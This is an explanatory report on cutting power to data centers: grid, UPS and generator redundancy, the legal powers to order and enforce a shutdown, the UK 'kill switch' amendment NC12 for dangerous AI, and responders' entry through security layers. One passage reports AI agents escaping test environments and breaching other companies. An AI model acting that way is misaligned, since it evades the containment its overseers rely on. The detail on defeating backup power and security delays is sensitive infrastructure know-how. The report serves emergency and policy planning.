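# Physically cutting the power to a data center: entry, switching and time required

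## The power supply of a data center and what "de-energized" means

A data center is a building, or a group of buildings, full of computers and the equipment that powers and cools them. Companies use data centers to run websites and payment systems, store records, and train and run artificial intelligence (AI) models. Occasionally, people outside the company need to shut one down. Firefighters may need the electricity off before they can put large amounts of water on a fire, and some proposals for dealing with a dangerous AI system rely on the authorities cutting its power. In either case, utility crews, firefighters or police with lawful authority would have to cut the power to a site designed to stay on.

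Opening the connection to the public grid does not normally de-energize a data center, because its backup power starts when the grid supply is lost. On July 22, 2026, after a conductor on a transmission line in northern Virginia pulled loose, data centers drawing about 3,800 megawatts (MW) switched from the grid to their own backup power, according to Wharton (2026), in *July 22, 2026 Dominion Load Transfer Event*. They switched without being asked, in two waves, both within about 90 seconds of the fault, and the customers moved the load back within 30 minutes. PJM, which operates the high-voltage grid in the region, explains that protection systems in data centers monitor the incoming voltage and may switch to on-site generation even during routine disturbances that the grid's own equipment clears correctly.

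The grid lost nearly 4 percent of its demand in about a minute and a half, but little changed inside the buildings. An engineer who designs such systems writes in Power Magazine that a fast electronic switch operates, a battery takes over the supply, the generators receive a start signal, and the computing continues.

### From the grid to the servers

A large data center draws power from the transmission system through an upstream substation, which belongs to the utility and is separate from the customer's equipment. *Large Loads* (Meier, Wright and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual path from there. A transformer lowers the voltage to about 11,000 to 15,000 volts. This is medium voltage (roughly 1,000 to 35,000 volts), the level at which a large site usually distributes its power. Switchgear (the enclosed breakers, switches and relays that connect, disconnect and protect circuits) divides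 the supply among the parts of the building. More transformers then lower the voltage to about 400 to 600 volts.

The power next passes through the uninterruptible power supply, or UPS, which runs the computers on batteries in an outage until generators take over. It then goes to power distribution units. Consulting-Specifying Engineer's *Know the electrical, power components in a data center* describes these as panels with individual circuit breakers for the racks, the tall frames that hold the servers. Finally, equipment in the rack converts the power to direct current at about 54 volts.

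Cooling and fire-suppression equipment usually has its own switchboards, separate from this chain, according to TestGuy's *Data Center Power Distribution Basics*, an electricians' reference page. The computers can therefore be without power while pumps and fans in the next room still run on several hundred volts.

In the design that Meier and colleagues describe, generators connect to the medium-voltage network, near the top of the building's own system. TestGuy notes that some sites connect them at low voltage instead. Batteries sit further down, in the UPS or beside the servers. Generators and batteries are both on the customer's side of the upstream substation, so they can still supply power after a utility opens the feed there.

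The UPS keeps the computers running when the incoming power fails. The most common type, the double-conversion UPS, converts incoming alternating current to direct current and then back to alternating current for the servers. Its battery is permanently connected to the direct-current stage, so if the incoming voltage collapses, the battery feeds that stage and the output continues without a gap.

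A data center can switch to backup power without a blackout. Manufacturers build most data center equipment to a published curve that shows how far the voltage may deviate from normal, and for how long, before the equipment may shut down or suffer damage. When the grid voltage goes outside the curve, the site switches to its batteries and, if the voltage does not recover soon, to its generators. A short circuit miles away can cause this switch. Meier and colleagues add that data center operators and vendors often keep the exact settings confidential, so a grid operator cannot easily predict at what voltage a given site will stop drawing power from the grid.

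### How long the backup lasts

Batteries cover minutes at most sites. Meier and colleagues list some common UPS runtimes, which they take from a 2020 source:

- one to two minutes at hyperscale sites, the very large ones (generally 500 MW or more) that typically serve a single customer
- five minutes at cloud sites and at colocation sites, where many customers rent space
- 10 to 15 minutes at sites that serve financial customers

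Other figures are a little higher. ACHR News, a cooling industry trade publication, gives 15 minutes or more for a battery UPS and up to a few minutes for one that stores energy in a spinning flywheel. The batteries at a Strasbourg data center that burned in 2021 lasted an estimated 20 minutes. A UPS runs longer when its load is small relative to its capacity, so responders can take little more than an order of magnitude from these figures. In an ordinary outage, the batteries typically carry the load for only a few seconds to tens of seconds before the generators take over.

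Sites that mainly train AI models are often an exception, and many have no UPS for their computers. Training software periodically saves a checkpoint, a snapshot of the work so far, and after a power failure the operator restarts the run from the last one. Some progress is lost, but the operators have judged that loss cheaper than batteries. A grid failure at such a site may well stop the computers at once, but it would not necessarily keep them stopped. Meier and colleagues list backup power as a normal feature of AI data centers, with or without a UPS, so the machines could restart on generators and resume from the last checkpoint, which would still be in storage. Sites that mix AI training with ordinary cloud work may have a UPS.

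Newer designs also move the batteries closer to the servers. The Open Compute Project, an industry group that publishes shared hardware designs, has specified racks that each contain a battery unit. Other designs put the batteries in a "sidecar," a cabinet next to the servers that holds the power equipment. Engineers are making these changes because AI hardware draws so much power. A single rack may need more than 500 kilowatts by 2030, and the proposed direct-current systems at 400 or 800 volts could support about a megawatt per rack. With batteries in these places, anyone who has to make the building safe may find stored energy throughout the computer hall as well as in a battery room.

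Published accounts are vague about how long a data center's generators can run on their stored fuel, partly because it varies so much. Neal, Gregg and Collins are firefighters in Loudoun County, Virginia, which has one of the densest clusters of data centers in the world. Their *Response Considerations for Data Centers* reports only that diesel tanks vary greatly in size with the facility and the number of generators. A 2 MW diesel generator at full load burns roughly 500 liters an hour, so 12,000 liters would run it for about a day. At half load the same fuel would last nearly two days, and a tanker delivery would extend that. Responders could reasonably wait for a battery to run down, but hardly for a generator to use up its diesel.

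The load also doesn't return to the grid as soon as the grid recovers. Meier and colleagues give a usual minimum generator running time of 20 to 30 minutes, which fits what happened in Virginia, where the load was back on the grid within half an hour.

### Redundant feeds and redundant generators

The path described so far has one of each component, but real sites duplicate much of it. Redundancy means having more feeds, generators or UPS units than the load requires, so that the computers keep running if one is lost. The Strasbourg site, for instance, had two redundant 20,000-volt links to the grid.

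Caterpillar, which makes generators, describes a backup arrangement called 2N, in which a site installs twice the capacity (N) that its load needs. A large site can group half of its generators into an "A" source and the other half into a "B" source, each with its own switchgear. Neal and colleagues give the example of a data center with eight generators, which may need only two or three at a time and may rotate the duty among them, so an idle generator can start at any moment. They warn firefighters that shutting down one generator may bring in the batteries and the other generators.

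At a redundant site, a report that "the power is off" may be true of one feed or one generator while every server continues to run.

### Load off and electrically safe

To de-energize something is to remove electrical power from it. The term doesn't specify what has lost power or whether the power could come back, and both matter in an emergency, so this section uses two narrower terms. *Load off* means that no power reaches the computers, though other equipment on the site may still be live. *Electrically safe* means that workers have isolated every source, locked it against reconnection and tested that no voltage remains, so that people can work on the equipment.

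Suppose an engineer turns off the UPS output in a small data center with one computer room, one utility feed, one generator and one UPS. The servers stop, and the site is load off. But the utility still feeds the switchgear and the input side of the UPS, and the batteries are still charged. If the grid failed an hour later, the generator would start automatically. An electrician who saw the dark servers, assumed the power was off and opened a cabinet could be killed by the live equipment inside.

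US workplace law makes much the same distinction. *Selection and use of work practices* (2022), part of the Code of Federal Regulations, requires employers to disconnect equipment from all sources of electrical energy before anyone works on it as de-energized. They must also release any stored electrical energy that could endanger people, and must normally put a lock and a tag on each disconnecting device. A qualified person must then verify that the equipment cannot restart, and test the parts that workers might touch. Under the rule, a circuit that is only switched off still counts as live until the locks or tags are on.

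The test must also check for backfeed, which is power arriving from an unexpected direction. According to preliminary findings in Wharton's presentation, one data center fed power back into the fault on the grid during the July 2026 event.

Other rules differ in detail. The US standard on electrical safety at work, as reproduced in EC&M's *NFPA 70E*, includes temporary grounding of the conductors, where needed for protection, in its definition of an "electrically safe work condition". British law distinguishes cutting off the supply from isolation. Under *Means for cutting off the supply and for isolation*, a site must have suitable means of doing both where necessary, and isolation requires a secure separation from every source of electrical energy.

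France's industrial accident investigators, BEA-RI, applied the idea to data centers in their report on the Strasbourg fire, *Rapport d’enquête sur l’incendie au sein du centre de stockage de données* (2022). They observe that a data center is self-sufficient in energy. Making the site safe for the emergency services therefore means stopping the main supply, neutralizing the generators and discharging the backup batteries. A switch can disconnect a battery from the servers, but the charge, which engineers call stranded energy, stays in the cells. A site can thus reach load off fairly quickly, some time before it is electrically safe.

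Many computer rooms have an emergency power-off button, which cuts power to the computing equipment and usually to its cooling. The button may cover only one room, or one zone within a room, so the rest of the building can keep running.

Some sites have no emergency power-off button. According to EC&M's *Emergency Power Off Systems Explained*, which predates the 2026 edition of the US electrical code, the code allows certain critical sites to omit one if they meet conditions that include having an approved procedure for removing power and qualified staff available around the clock to advise emergency responders. Where a button exists, it does not always disconnect every battery. An older hardware manual, IBM's *Computer room emergency power off*, warns that a computer with its own internal battery keeps running after the room's emergency power-off is used, unless the installer has wired the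 two systems together. Designers of racks with built-in batteries face the same question. The button alone never makes equipment electrically safe, because the US workplace rule forbids relying on a push button as the only means of de-energizing a circuit.

### One building and a campus

Much of the practical advice for firefighters concerns a single building, often a single room, but the newest sites are much bigger. *Data centers are booming* (2025), from the IAFF, the main firefighters' union in the United States and Canada, describes campuses planned near Dallas that will each have several two-story buildings and cover up to 300 acres, about six times the size of an average data center campus. Meier and colleagues put the large new loads joining the US grid, led by data centers, at 500 MW to 1.5 GW per site.

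Operators build large data centers in modular blocks, so each building on a campus tends to repeat the same pattern of transformers, switchgear, generators and batteries. A 500 MW campus backed up entirely by 2.5 MW diesel generators would need 200 of them, not counting spares. Some campuses lack full backup and some use larger generators, but a large site can easily have hundreds of separate power sources.

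A data center may also have several grid connections. NERC, which writes reliability standards for the North American grid, is drafting rules for what it calls computational load sites. The draft that Wharton summarizes defines such a site as one or more buildings or other installations, and the registration rules allow for one or more points of connection to the grid. Disconnecting one feed might cut power to only one building, or to none if the feeds back each other up.

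Some campuses also have their own power plant. This is common enough that NERC's *Computational Load Modeling, Studies, Instrumentation, Commissioning, Operations, Protection, and Control* (2026), an alert to the power industry in May 2026, expressly covers computing loads that connect together with generation on or near the same site. Unlike a backup generator, such a plant may run all the time as the ordinary source of supply. If it is built to run apart from the grid, opening the grid connection does not cause a changeover. On-site generation can include gas turbines and fuel cells as well as diesels, and stopping it is separate from anything the utility does at its substation.

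### Who is involved, and in which emergencies

The company that owns a data center may not be the one that runs it, and NERC's draft rules register the owner and the operator separately. The operator's engineers know the power system and normally do the switching on site. At a colocation site, tenants rent the space and often own the computers in it, while the landlord looks after the building and its power. The person who can shut down a program and the person who can open a breaker may therefore work for different companies, and may never have spoken before an emergency.

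The utility controls the supply up to the customer's equipment. The fire service normally provides the incident commander, the officer in charge of an emergency scene, but firefighters depend heavily on people who know the building. The IAFF article tells crews to expect an escort from site security and to work closely with the engineers, and Neal and colleagues call facility personnel essential in any emergency. Police may have to secure the site or enforce an order, but they have no particular expertise in switching off a high-power installation.

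In a fire, all these people usually want the same thing. The operator called the fire service and wants the building saved. Crews need the part of the site where they are working to be electrically safe, or as close to it as possible, before they use much water or open equipment. The other buildings on a campus can often stay on, which may well be preferable because hospitals, emergency lines and other users rely on the computers.

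Load off would be enough to carry out an order to stop a dangerous AI system, since halting the computing doesn't require anyone to spray water or reach into a cabinet. But both main and backup power would have to stay off in every building where the system was running, for as long as the order lasted. Opening a breaker would not be enough if anyone on site could close it again or if a generator could still start. Crews who had to keep the power off for days would probably need to isolate and lock the sources, as electricians do, even if no one touched a server.

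## Who may order a shutdown and who may carry it out

Cutting electricity to someone else's data center requires three separate legal powers: to order the shutdown, to enter the premises, and to operate the equipment. In an ordinary fire, people rarely notice the distinction because the operator consents to all three.

If the operator refuses to shut down, those with the authority to order it may be unable to carry it out. A fire officer may have the right to force a door but have nobody on the crew who can safely open a medium-voltage breaker. A court or a minister may be able to order the shutdown but has no crew to perform it. The site's engineers can open the breaker, but they work for the company that is refusing.

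### Ordering the power off

In the United States, fire officers get their powers from state statutes and from fire codes that states and cities adopt. The International Fire Code, a model code that most states use in some form, gives the officer in charge at a fire or other emergency control of operations there. It also allows the fire code official to have a building's utility service disconnected to keep crews safe or remove an immediate hazard. The official must first notify the utility and, where possible, the owner and occupant. If there is no time to do so, the official must give written notice afterward.

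State law may set narrower conditions. Virginia's statute on the officer in charge, section 27-15.1 of the state code, applies to an actual or imminent fire, explosion or uncontrolled release of hazardous materials that threatens life or property. That clearly covers a burning battery room but probably not a threat from a computer program.

In England and Wales, section 44 of the Fire and Rescue Services Act 2004 lets an authorized firefighter who reasonably believes that a fire has broken out, or is about to, do anything he or she reasonably believes necessary to put it out, prevent it, or protect life or property. That should cover having the electricity cut. The power also applies in other emergencies, but only for carrying out the fire authority's functions in relation to them. The Act defines an emergency as something likely to cause death, serious injury, serious illness or serious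 harm to the environment.

In England and Wales, fire authorities can also act before a fire starts. The Regulatory Reform (Fire Safety) Order 2005 lets them prohibit the use of premises if fire poses a serious enough risk to people. The prohibition stays in force during an appeal unless the court suspends it. The operator would have to stop using the building, but a prohibition notice does not itself disconnect the power.

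A utility does not normally need anyone's order to disconnect a customer that poses an electrical danger. The Texas utility commission's disconnection rule, for example, lets an electric utility cut off a customer without notice for as long as a known dangerous condition exists. In Britain, the Electricity Safety, Quality and Continuity Regulations 2002 let the local network operator disconnect an unsafe installation. The operator must usually give the customer notice and time to fix the fault, but it may act at once if safety requires it. Both rules mainly address hazards such as bad wiring and were not written with the customer's computing in mind.

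Police have no comparable general power over a building's electricity in either country. They can keep people out, protect the crews and enforce a court's order, but someone else normally has to decide to cut the power.

### Entering the premises

In the United States, the Fourth Amendment protects businesses as well as homes from unreasonable searches. In *See v. City of Seattle* (1967), the Supreme Court overturned the conviction of a warehouse owner who had refused to let a fire inspector in without a warrant. A routine inspection of the private parts of a data center therefore needs consent or a warrant.

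Firefighters need no warrant to enter a burning building, and they may stay for a reasonable time afterwards to find the cause. The Supreme Court held this in *Michigan v. Tyler* (1978), which arose from a fire at a furniture store. Police can also enter without a warrant in some emergencies. *Brigham City v. Stuart* (2006) allowed officers into a house because they had an objectively reasonable basis for believing that someone inside was injured or about to be.

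In England and Wales, section 44 of the 2004 Act lets firefighters enter without the owner's consent, by force if necessary, and makes it an offense to obstruct them. Police may enter without a warrant under section 17 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 to save life or limb or to prevent serious damage to property. In *Syed v. Director of Public Prosecutions* (2010), the High Court held that concern for somebody's welfare is not enough to meet this test.

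In Britain, the Rights of Entry (Gas and Electricity Boards) Act 1954 generally requires utility staff to have the occupier's consent or a magistrate's warrant before they use their statutory rights of entry. They need neither in an emergency, when they have reasonable cause to believe that life or property is in danger and that they must enter immediately. The utility may not need to enter a data center at all, since it can disconnect the feed at its own upstream substation.

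If there is time, police can ask a court for a search warrant. US Federal Rule of Criminal Procedure 41 allows warrants for evidence of a crime and for property used, or intended for use, in committing one. English magistrates can issue warrants to search for evidence of serious offenses, including serious computer crime. Police have entered hosting sites under this kind of authority.

A search warrant is an awkward basis for a shutdown because it allows officers to look for things and take them away. Seizing a server means disconnecting it, and a court might approve that for a rack or a room. A warrant to stop every machine on a 500 MW campus would be much harder to fit within the ordinary purpose of a search.

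### The ownership boundary

A person allowed into the room is not necessarily competent to operate the equipment in it. If work requires technical knowledge or experience to prevent danger, Britain's Electricity at Work Regulations 1989 require the people doing it to have that knowledge or experience, or to be suitably supervised. US workplace rules also limit work on or near live equipment to people with the right training. Firefighters and police officers seldom have that training for medium-voltage switchgear.

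Utility crews have the authority to carry out a shutdown, but only on the utility's part of the system. That part ends at what the US National Electrical Code calls the service point, where the utility's equipment connects to the wiring of the premises. Contracts and service rules fix its exact position at each site. The utility owns the equipment, has the drawings and controls the switching on its side of the service point, and the customer does the same on the other side.

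A utility may agree at once to open its own feed but refuse to touch the customer's switchgear a few meters away, as the local utility did at the Strasbourg fire. This refusal can be reasonable, because the crew may never have seen the equipment and may not know what else feeds it or whether someone is working further down the line. The utility may also be held responsible if a mistake injures site staff or destroys equipment that the fire hadn't reached.

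The generators and the UPS are on the customer's side, so an order to the utility alone would not normally cut power to the site's equipment.

Texas has gone further than most places in giving grid operators a way to disconnect large customers. Senate Bill 6, enacted in 2025, requires arrangements, including any necessary equipment, for cutting the grid supply to new loads of 75 MW or more when the system operator has to impose blackouts. The law is meant to deal with electricity shortages, though, and a data center can help relieve a shortage by switching to its own generators while its computers keep running.

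Courts can sometimes order third parties to help law enforcement. In *United States v. New York Telephone Co.* (1977), the Supreme Court upheld an order that a telephone company give the FBI technical assistance with surveillance of two lines. A judge might use the same authority, the All Writs Act, to order a utility to disconnect a feed or a switchgear contractor to assist officers on site. But the Court stressed that the telephone company's help took little effort. Shutting down a campus is a much bigger request, so the case does not settle whether a court could order help with it.

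### A danger in the software

Suppose a data center is running an AI system that the authorities believe is dangerous. There is no fire or wiring fault, and the operator says the authorities are wrong and refuses to stop the system.

The fire service has very little legal basis for shutting down a data center to stop a computer program. In Virginia the statute's conditions are not met. Under the International Fire Code an official could argue that the system is an "immediate hazard", but that would stretch a code about fires, explosions and dangerous buildings. The English definition of an emergency is wide enough to include software that is about to kill people, for example by disabling a hospital's equipment, but firefighters would still have to connect their actions to one of the fire authority's functions, and stopping a computer program is not an obvious one.

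The data center's installation is not electrically dangerous, and a utility that cut off a large customer after only a phone call could face an enormous claim. Its lawyers would almost certainly ask for a court order or a government direction.

Police would have a better case if the threat to life were specific and immediate. An officer who reasonably believed that a program in the building was interfering with a water supply, and that going in would save lives, might satisfy the American or the English test. The English power, however, is to enter and search, with no mention of switching off equipment. If the fear were only that a model might become dangerous in a few weeks, neither test would be met.

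A warrant requires a suspected crime. Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes it a serious offense for a person to do something they know is unauthorized if it causes, or risks, serious damage to human welfare or national security. If an AI system broke into other computers without anyone telling it to, police might struggle to say who had committed the offense, although they could still investigate. Training a powerful model is not in itself a crime under the Act.

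The strongest existing legal basis for ordering a shutdown in the United Kingdom is the national emergency powers in Part 2 of the Civil Contingencies Act 2004. The government can make emergency regulations when an event threatens serious damage to human welfare, which includes loss of life and disruption to energy, communications or health services. The regulations can create criminal offenses and allow property to be taken or destroyed. But the need must be urgent, and existing law must be inadequate or too slow. The regulations lapse after seven days unless both Houses of Parliament approve them, and after 30 days in any case, although the government can make new ones. The government did not use Part 2 even during the COVID-19 pandemic, so nobody knows how well it would work against a data center.

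American law is more scattered. Section 606 of the Communications Act of 1934 lets the president close facilities for wire communication after proclaiming a state or threat of war, but it is doubtful whether a building full of AI processors is such a facility. State governors have emergency powers too. In California, "cyberterrorism" is a listed cause for a state of emergency, during which the governor may commandeer private property. A president who acted without a statute would face the precedent of *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952), in which the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not seize the country's steel mills to avert a wartime strike.

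In a catastrophe, a determined government could probably find some legal authority to order a shutdown. It would have to do so under pressure, while the operator's lawyers argued against it, and it would still need people who could operate the equipment.

### Amendment NC12

In 2026 Alex Sobel, a Labour member of the UK Parliament, proposed letting ministers take "last-resort powers" to shut down a data center, or an AI system in one. His *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (Sobel, 2026) was an amendment to a government bill, then in the House of Commons, that extends British cybersecurity rules to data centers, among others. Eleven other MPs signed it, from Labour, the Conservatives and Plaid Cymru, along with an independent. Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems* reports that ControlAI, a group that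 campaigns for stricter AI regulation, backed the plan.

NC12 would not have created the power directly. It would have allowed the government to create it by regulations, which would have filled in the detail. The trigger is an "AI security or operational emergency", and the Secretary of State must have reasonable grounds to believe that three things are true:

- a relevant network or information system has suffered a security or operational compromise
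- the use or operation of an AI system in a data center caused the compromise or contributed to it
- the compromise poses a catastrophic risk, meaning a reasonable likelihood of large-scale disruption to essential services, a serious loss of national security capability, or severe, large-scale harm to human life

The power to order a shutdown could also cover a human attacker using an AI tool, not just an AI system acting on its own, if the likely damage were great enough.

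Once the test is met, the minister can direct the shutdown. The minister must then report to Parliament within seven days and take all reasonable steps to arrange a debate in each House. NC12 does not define "shutdown", so stopping the software might satisfy a direction, as might bringing the whole building to load off. It does not cover generators, batteries or how long a site must stay off, except that the operator would have to report the incident and take steps to prevent another before reopening.

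Under the proposal, the regulations would have to require data centers that train or run AI to install the equipment they need to comply with a shutdown, have a secure channel for the minister's instructions, and hold regular emergency exercises. Failing to meet these requirements would be an offense.

The regulations could allow the minister, or a person the minister designates, to close an operator's premises, turn systems off or require someone else to do so, and take any other action necessary to control the risk. The minister or designated person could act if the minister reasonably believed that the operator had committed that offense, was committing it, or might be about to.

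The offense covers breaches of the requirements on operators, such as the equipment and the drills, but the clause does not make disobeying the shutdown direction a separate offense. The regulations could probably cover disobedience by making compliance with the direction one of the requirements. The clause also doesn't mention forced entry. A power to close premises and turn off systems rather implies a power to force entry, but since *Entick v. Carrington* (1765) English courts have expected clear legal authority before officials enter private property, so a careful drafter would write the entry power into the regulations.

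Court review would come after the minister had acted. The minister would have to give the operator written notice of the action and the reasons for it as soon as reasonably practicable, and tell the operator of its right to go to the High Court. The court could confirm, change or cancel the requirements, add new ones, or order compensation. The clause only requires notice of action already taken, although Computer Weekly describes the plan as giving operators as much notice as possible before a shutdown. An operator that learned of a planned shutdown could perhaps still ask a judge for an urgent order.

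### From the Commons to the October clause

MPs debated the bill on June 16, 2026, with NC12 among the many proposed changes. They voted on only three, according to Valerie Vaz MP's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026), and rejected one of those, on digital sovereignty, by 255 votes to 77. MLex's *UK cyber bill document sets out proposed changes to NIS framework* (2026) records that the bill went to the House of Lords the next day. It did not include the shutdown power.

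The bill already let ministers give directions to regulated companies for reasons of national security. UK Parliament's *Third Marshalled List of Amendments* (2026) includes government amendments from Baroness Lloyd of Effra that would widen this power. Under one new kind of direction, the minister could order a company to stop using, remove or disable someone else's goods or services if the company's use of them could put national security at risk.

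This kind of direction might cover an AI model a data center operator gets from an outside supplier. It is less drastic than NC12 and has more conditions. The minister must consider the direction necessary and proportionate, and must consult both companies where practicable, unless national security requires otherwise. The company must have a reasonable period to comply. If it refuses, the government can inspect and impose penalties, but the amendments do not provide for sending anyone in to turn off the machines. The direction would also not suit a developer running its own model in its own building, because the risk must come from something another person provides.

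Peers revived the shutdown idea in September, when Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, proposed emergency powers that would include shutting down data centers when national security was at risk. ITPro's *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* (2026) links the timing to recent admissions by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta that AI agents had escaped test environments and breached other companies. US lawmakers had responded to the OpenAI incidents with proposals including the AI Kill Switch Act.

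Within days, the British government rejected the call for an AI kill switch. The Cabinet Office's position was that the country "cannot simply turn AI off", Lloyd (2026) reported on September 12 in *UK Government rejects call for ‘kill switch’ to stop attack by rogue AI*. But in a letter to a parliamentary committee on September 23, the AI minister, Narayan (2026), wrote that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration".

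On October 19 the government tabled an amendment to help it understand how AI cybersecurity incidents happen and prevent repeats, with regulations and an industry consultation to follow, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026), an opinion piece critical of the amendment, describes it as giving broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their platforms and make developers test their models, with sanctions for those that refuse. Neither account describes a power to shut down a data center.

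By then the bill had reached its last substantive stage for amendments, and Smith expected the debate on October 26 to be the only real chance to examine the clause. On November 30 Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on countries to agree that humans must always retain control over AI systems. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out this principle, which does not give anyone a legal right to enter a building or open a breaker.

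### Would the power help?

Supporters of a shutdown power first point out that the law does not provide one. In *Preparedness for National Emergencies*, Sobel (2026) told MPs on June 2 that there is "no big red button to shut down a data centre" and that most of the public would be surprised to learn this. Sobel wanted the power to cover AI-driven cyberattacks and the development of superintelligent AI in British data centers. Andrea Miotti, the head of ControlAI, made the same two arguments in a post that Computer Weekly quoted.

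NC12 suits the first threat much better than the second. Sobel said that the government should be able to act where there is enough evidence that things *will* go wrong, but the clause applies only after a compromise has happened. The AI system must also be available to a substantial number of people in the UK, or to providers of essential services. The minister therefore could not use the clause against a developer who was privately training a dangerous model that had no customers and had not yet been compromised. The clause mentions superintelligent AI only as one subject of a report that the government would have to publish every six months.

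The government's main objection was that Britain would be acting alone. Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026) quotes a BBC report in which a spokesperson said that even if Britain cut off access to a dangerous model, people in other countries could still build or misuse such systems. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, made a similar point, saying that Britain would still be "steamrolled" by superintelligences built in the United States.

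This objection is strong if the aim is to stop superintelligence by acting from London, but weaker if the aim is to stop a cyberattack running on computers in, say, Slough. Shutting those computers down could interrupt the attack even if the same model remained available abroad, and a few hours' interruption might help a hospital a lot. The attacker could move to foreign machines, but that takes time and may not always work. The spokesperson also spoke of blocking access to models, which might well leave the machines running, whereas NC12 would stop the machines.

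A second objection to NC12 is that the government already has the Civil Contingencies Act. This is a fair objection to the power to give orders, which alone would have added fairly little to existing law. The better argument for NC12 was its equipment and exercises. Once an emergency has begun, it is too late to install a secure channel or hold drills, and an unprepared site could be slow to carry out an order.

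Many data centers serve thousands of customers, so a minister who shut one down to stop a single AI system might also cut off a hospital's access to its records. NC12 would have let the minister shut down the AI system alone, which is better if the operator can separate it from the rest. But the clause does not expressly require the minister to choose the less damaging option, whereas the government's own amendments include a proportionality test. British human rights law might impose such a requirement, and the High Court could order compensation, but neither would restore service immediately.

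A hostile state would want to control a secure channel that can turn off data centers, because it could use the channel as a weapon. In the same Commons debate, transcribed in Westminster Brief's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026), one MP mentioned hundreds of Chinese-made buses in Norway and Denmark that contained kill switches. Mark Boost, who runs the British cloud company Civo, supported the Lords proposal but told ITPro that Britain's dependence on foreign technology already gives other countries an effective kill switch over its infrastructure. A human check at the data center would reduce the risk of a false order, but it would slow the shutdown somewhat and again rely on the operator's staff.

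NC12 does not specify who would carry out the shutdown if those staff refused. The minister could designate a person to turn systems off, but the clause doesn't require that person to be an electrical engineer, to know the site or to have taken part in its exercises. To be able to use this legal power against an unwilling operator, a government would have to recruit and train such people well in advance.

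## How emergency responders get into a secured site

Operators design data centers to keep strangers out, and a fire crew on its first visit faces the same barriers as any other stranger, even if it has a legal right to enter. How quickly the crew reaches the right room depends largely on whether someone with access is there to let it through.

### The layers of security

Large data centers have several nested layers of security. A fence or wall, usually with cameras, surrounds the property. Vehicles enter through a gate, where guards check the occupants. People then show identification and collect a badge in a guarded lobby. Inside, locked doors with card readers, and sometimes fingerprint or iris scanners, divide the building into zones. Employees' cards open only the zones their job requires. Rooms containing switchgear, UPS units and batteries are normally locked too, and a server technician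 may not have access to them.

An executive at one American campus told a reporter for Data Center Frontier's *DCF Tours* that people have to prove who they are six times to get in. The executive presented this as a selling point because customers pay partly for the protection of their equipment.

A utility crew working at the upstream substation may avoid these layers, but anyone who must stop the generators or the UPS will probably have to pass through most of them.

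### Detection, delay and response

Security engineers often analyze a protected site in terms of detection, delay and response. Sandia National Laboratories, a US government laboratory, helped develop this approach to protect nuclear material. After a sensor, camera or guard detects an intruder, the remaining barriers slow the intruder while guards or police travel to the site. The protection works if this delay is longer than the response time.

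If an alarm goes off at the fence, the remaining barriers would hold an intruder for 15 minutes, and the police need 10 minutes to arrive, they get there with five minutes to spare. If the barriers held for only eight minutes, the police would be two minutes late. The barriers only need to delay an intruder until someone arrives, so they don't have to be impossible to pass. Delay before the alarm doesn't count, because nobody is on the way yet.

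In a fire, response time is measured from when a detector picks up smoke. The fire crew has to get through the same barriers as an intruder would, and the fire grows in the meantime. If the crew takes eight minutes to drive to the site and another 12 to get from the gate to the fire, it starts work after 20 minutes. If checks and locked doors take up 10 of those 12 minutes, security measures account for half of the total.

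Access control is designed to let employees through quickly while keeping intruders out, so the same door can delay an employee for a few seconds and an intruder for many minutes. An operator can therefore speed up rescuers without weakening the barriers by arranging in advance for the system and its guards to treat them as authorized. Building codes offer rescuers only limited help because they require that people inside be able to get out quickly, and a door that opens freely from the inside can still be locked from the outside.

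### The Loudoun County account

*Challenges to Incident Response at Secured Data Centers*, an ASIS International article for security professionals, describes what happens when a fire crew meets these layers. Adam Barowy, a research engineer at the UL Fire Safety Research Institute, and Jasen Dodson, a battalion chief in Loudoun County, Virginia, wrote it when the county had more than 200 data centers.

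The delays start at the gate. Many sites admit only one vehicle at a time, so fire engines have to queue, and a long vehicle such as a ladder truck may not fit. Security policy may require guards to check and record every license plate and crew member's identity. In extreme cases, guards have inspected the underside of fire vehicles before letting them in.

Barowy and Dodson do not say how many minutes this adds, but if a guard spent two minutes on each vehicle, the sixth in line would wait 10 minutes before its own check began. A small alarm might bring only one or two vehicles, but a serious fire would bring many more, so the checks would cause longer delays at more serious fires.

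Once inside, the crew has to get through more controlled doors and find its way around buildings that Barowy and Dodson call immense and maze-like. Security policy typically rules out maps, and the markings often do not show where a person is in the building or where hazards such as the batteries are. This matters more at sites with lithium batteries throughout the building, because the fire may be almost anywhere.

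Neal and colleagues, writing earlier about the same county, warned of limited access and long central hallways, which force crews to lay very long hoses or find another way in. Dodson later told the IAFF that crews should carry in every tool they might need because walking back to the truck takes so long. He also listed radio problems as a difficulty. A crew deep inside a building that cannot reach the command post by radio has to send someone back or carry on without instructions.

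The fire service therefore depends on the staff to guide it. Data centers employ few people for their size, and on some shifts one person may look after several buildings. That person has to meet the crew, open the doors, explain the alarm panel and perhaps switch equipment off. Smoke could incapacitate the guide, particularly if they investigated the alarm before the crew arrived. Neal and colleagues report that staff commonly do this, because the detection system often alerts the building's engineers before anyone calls the fire department.

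Loudoun's firefighters probably know data centers as well as any in the world, so their account deserves weight. The delays they describe come from ordinary calls to sites whose owners wanted them there. Dodson said in March 2025 that the county had not had a serious data center fire, only calls that tended to be small electrical fires. Crews in a county with one data center would presumably know less about it and take longer.

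### Planning before the emergency

Neal and colleagues advise fire departments to tour a data center before an emergency occurs there. They recommend that crews use the tour to meet the engineers and security staff, explain how the department would respond, and ask about the site's own emergency plan. Responders and the operator should then prepare a pre-incident plan that records access, hazards, shutoffs and contacts. They consider the tour most important in older buildings converted into data centers, where cables may run through large holes between floors and diesel tanks may be in unexpected places.

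Some fire departments start preparing before a site opens. In Red Oak, Texas, where three large data centers were due to open in 2026, the fire department appointed one person to handle compliance with fire standards and any concerns specific to the department.

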